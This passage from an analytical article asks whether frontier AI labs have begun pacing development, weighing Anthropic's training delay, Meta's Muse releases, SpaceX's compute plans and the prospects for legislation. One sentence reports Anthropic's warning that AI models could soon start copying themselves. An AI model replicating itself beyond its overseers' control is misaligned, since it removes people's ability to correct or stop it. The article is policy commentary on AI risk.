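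Despite its delay, Anthropic still had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to a securities filing of 2 November reported by Fortune. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic can use the computers to serve customers as well as to train models, and it probably made many of the commitments before September. But it can afford them only if its revenue grows enormously, which will be harder if it keeps holding back its best models. Basu reports that in its leaked prospectus, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

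Musk does not appear to have changed the plan for SpaceX that he announced in August. The plan is to grow from about one gigawatt of AI computing to ten by the end of 2027, which would require adding the equivalent of Colossus 2, the company's largest data centre, every seven or eight weeks. SpaceX may miss that target, as builders of large projects often do, but that would not mean it was deliberately pacing development.

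### Did Meta end any hope of pacing?

According to the headline of Forlini's 13 October article, Meta's new Muse models "kill any hopes" of pacing the frontier, because one company's refusal to slow down could force the others to speed up again.

The models were good enough to make this a serious threat. In Meta's own tests, they beat GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 in areas such as coding and memory. Among outside testers, Artificial Analysis called them "a material jump in intelligence over previous Meta models", and Vals ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic both released newer models within about six weeks. Both companies must have been working on those models long before 12 October, so the releases don't necessarily mean that they sped up in response to the defection.

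Less than seven weeks after the article, Anthropic announced that it had postponed its next training run, so Meta's refusal did not stop a rival from slowing down temporarily. A company ahead of Meta can lose some of its lead and still be ahead, and Meta may again have been a month or two behind by then.

The argument is stronger against a long slowdown. A six-week slowdown would use up much of such a lead, and an agreement among the other companies to slow down for a year would probably not survive if Meta kept releasing better models every three months. Only a law could force Meta to slow down, which helps explain why Amodei's second essay is mostly about legislation. The prospects for legislation in the House had improved because Democrats won a majority there in November. Johnson reports that Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, had said in September that regulating AI would be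 a top priority if they did. But the president still opposed slowing down.

### Has pacing begun?

Someone who thinks it has can point out that twelve weeks is a short time. If Anthropic starts its next pretraining run in January, the model may not reach customers until well into 2027, and the delay won't show in the gap between releases until then. Amodei also describes the November steps as experiments that Anthropic hopes to formalise. On this view, it is unreasonable to judge pacing by models that were nearly finished when he proposed it.

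The other view is that the companies changed what they said much more than what they did. Anthropic warned in October that AI models could start to copy themselves "within months", Forlini reports, and released Fable 5.2 four weeks later. Häggström compared the 14-day wait in Amodei's second essay to a driver in fog slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 instead of 50. He wants the companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness of the danger. Bloggers who worry about AI had split over that proposal in November.

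His figure is roughly fair for the wait alone. If Anthropic made a frontier model every 58 days and did no other capability research during the 14-day wait, each cycle would take 72 days and the car would slow to about 73. Since researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, the true figure is closer to 90. But he leaves out the training delay and the staff changes, which probably slow Anthropic more than the wait does.

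The evidence up to late November fits the sceptics' view better. OpenAI paused in September after an accident, but by November it had released a new model and was testing an even stronger one. Anthropic's later delays are a real but modest change, and no other company has announced anything similar. The next test is in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether its safety work is good enough to begin training. If it extends the delay while OpenAI and Meta carry on, it will have chosen to do something that Kaplan said in February it no longer made sense to promise.
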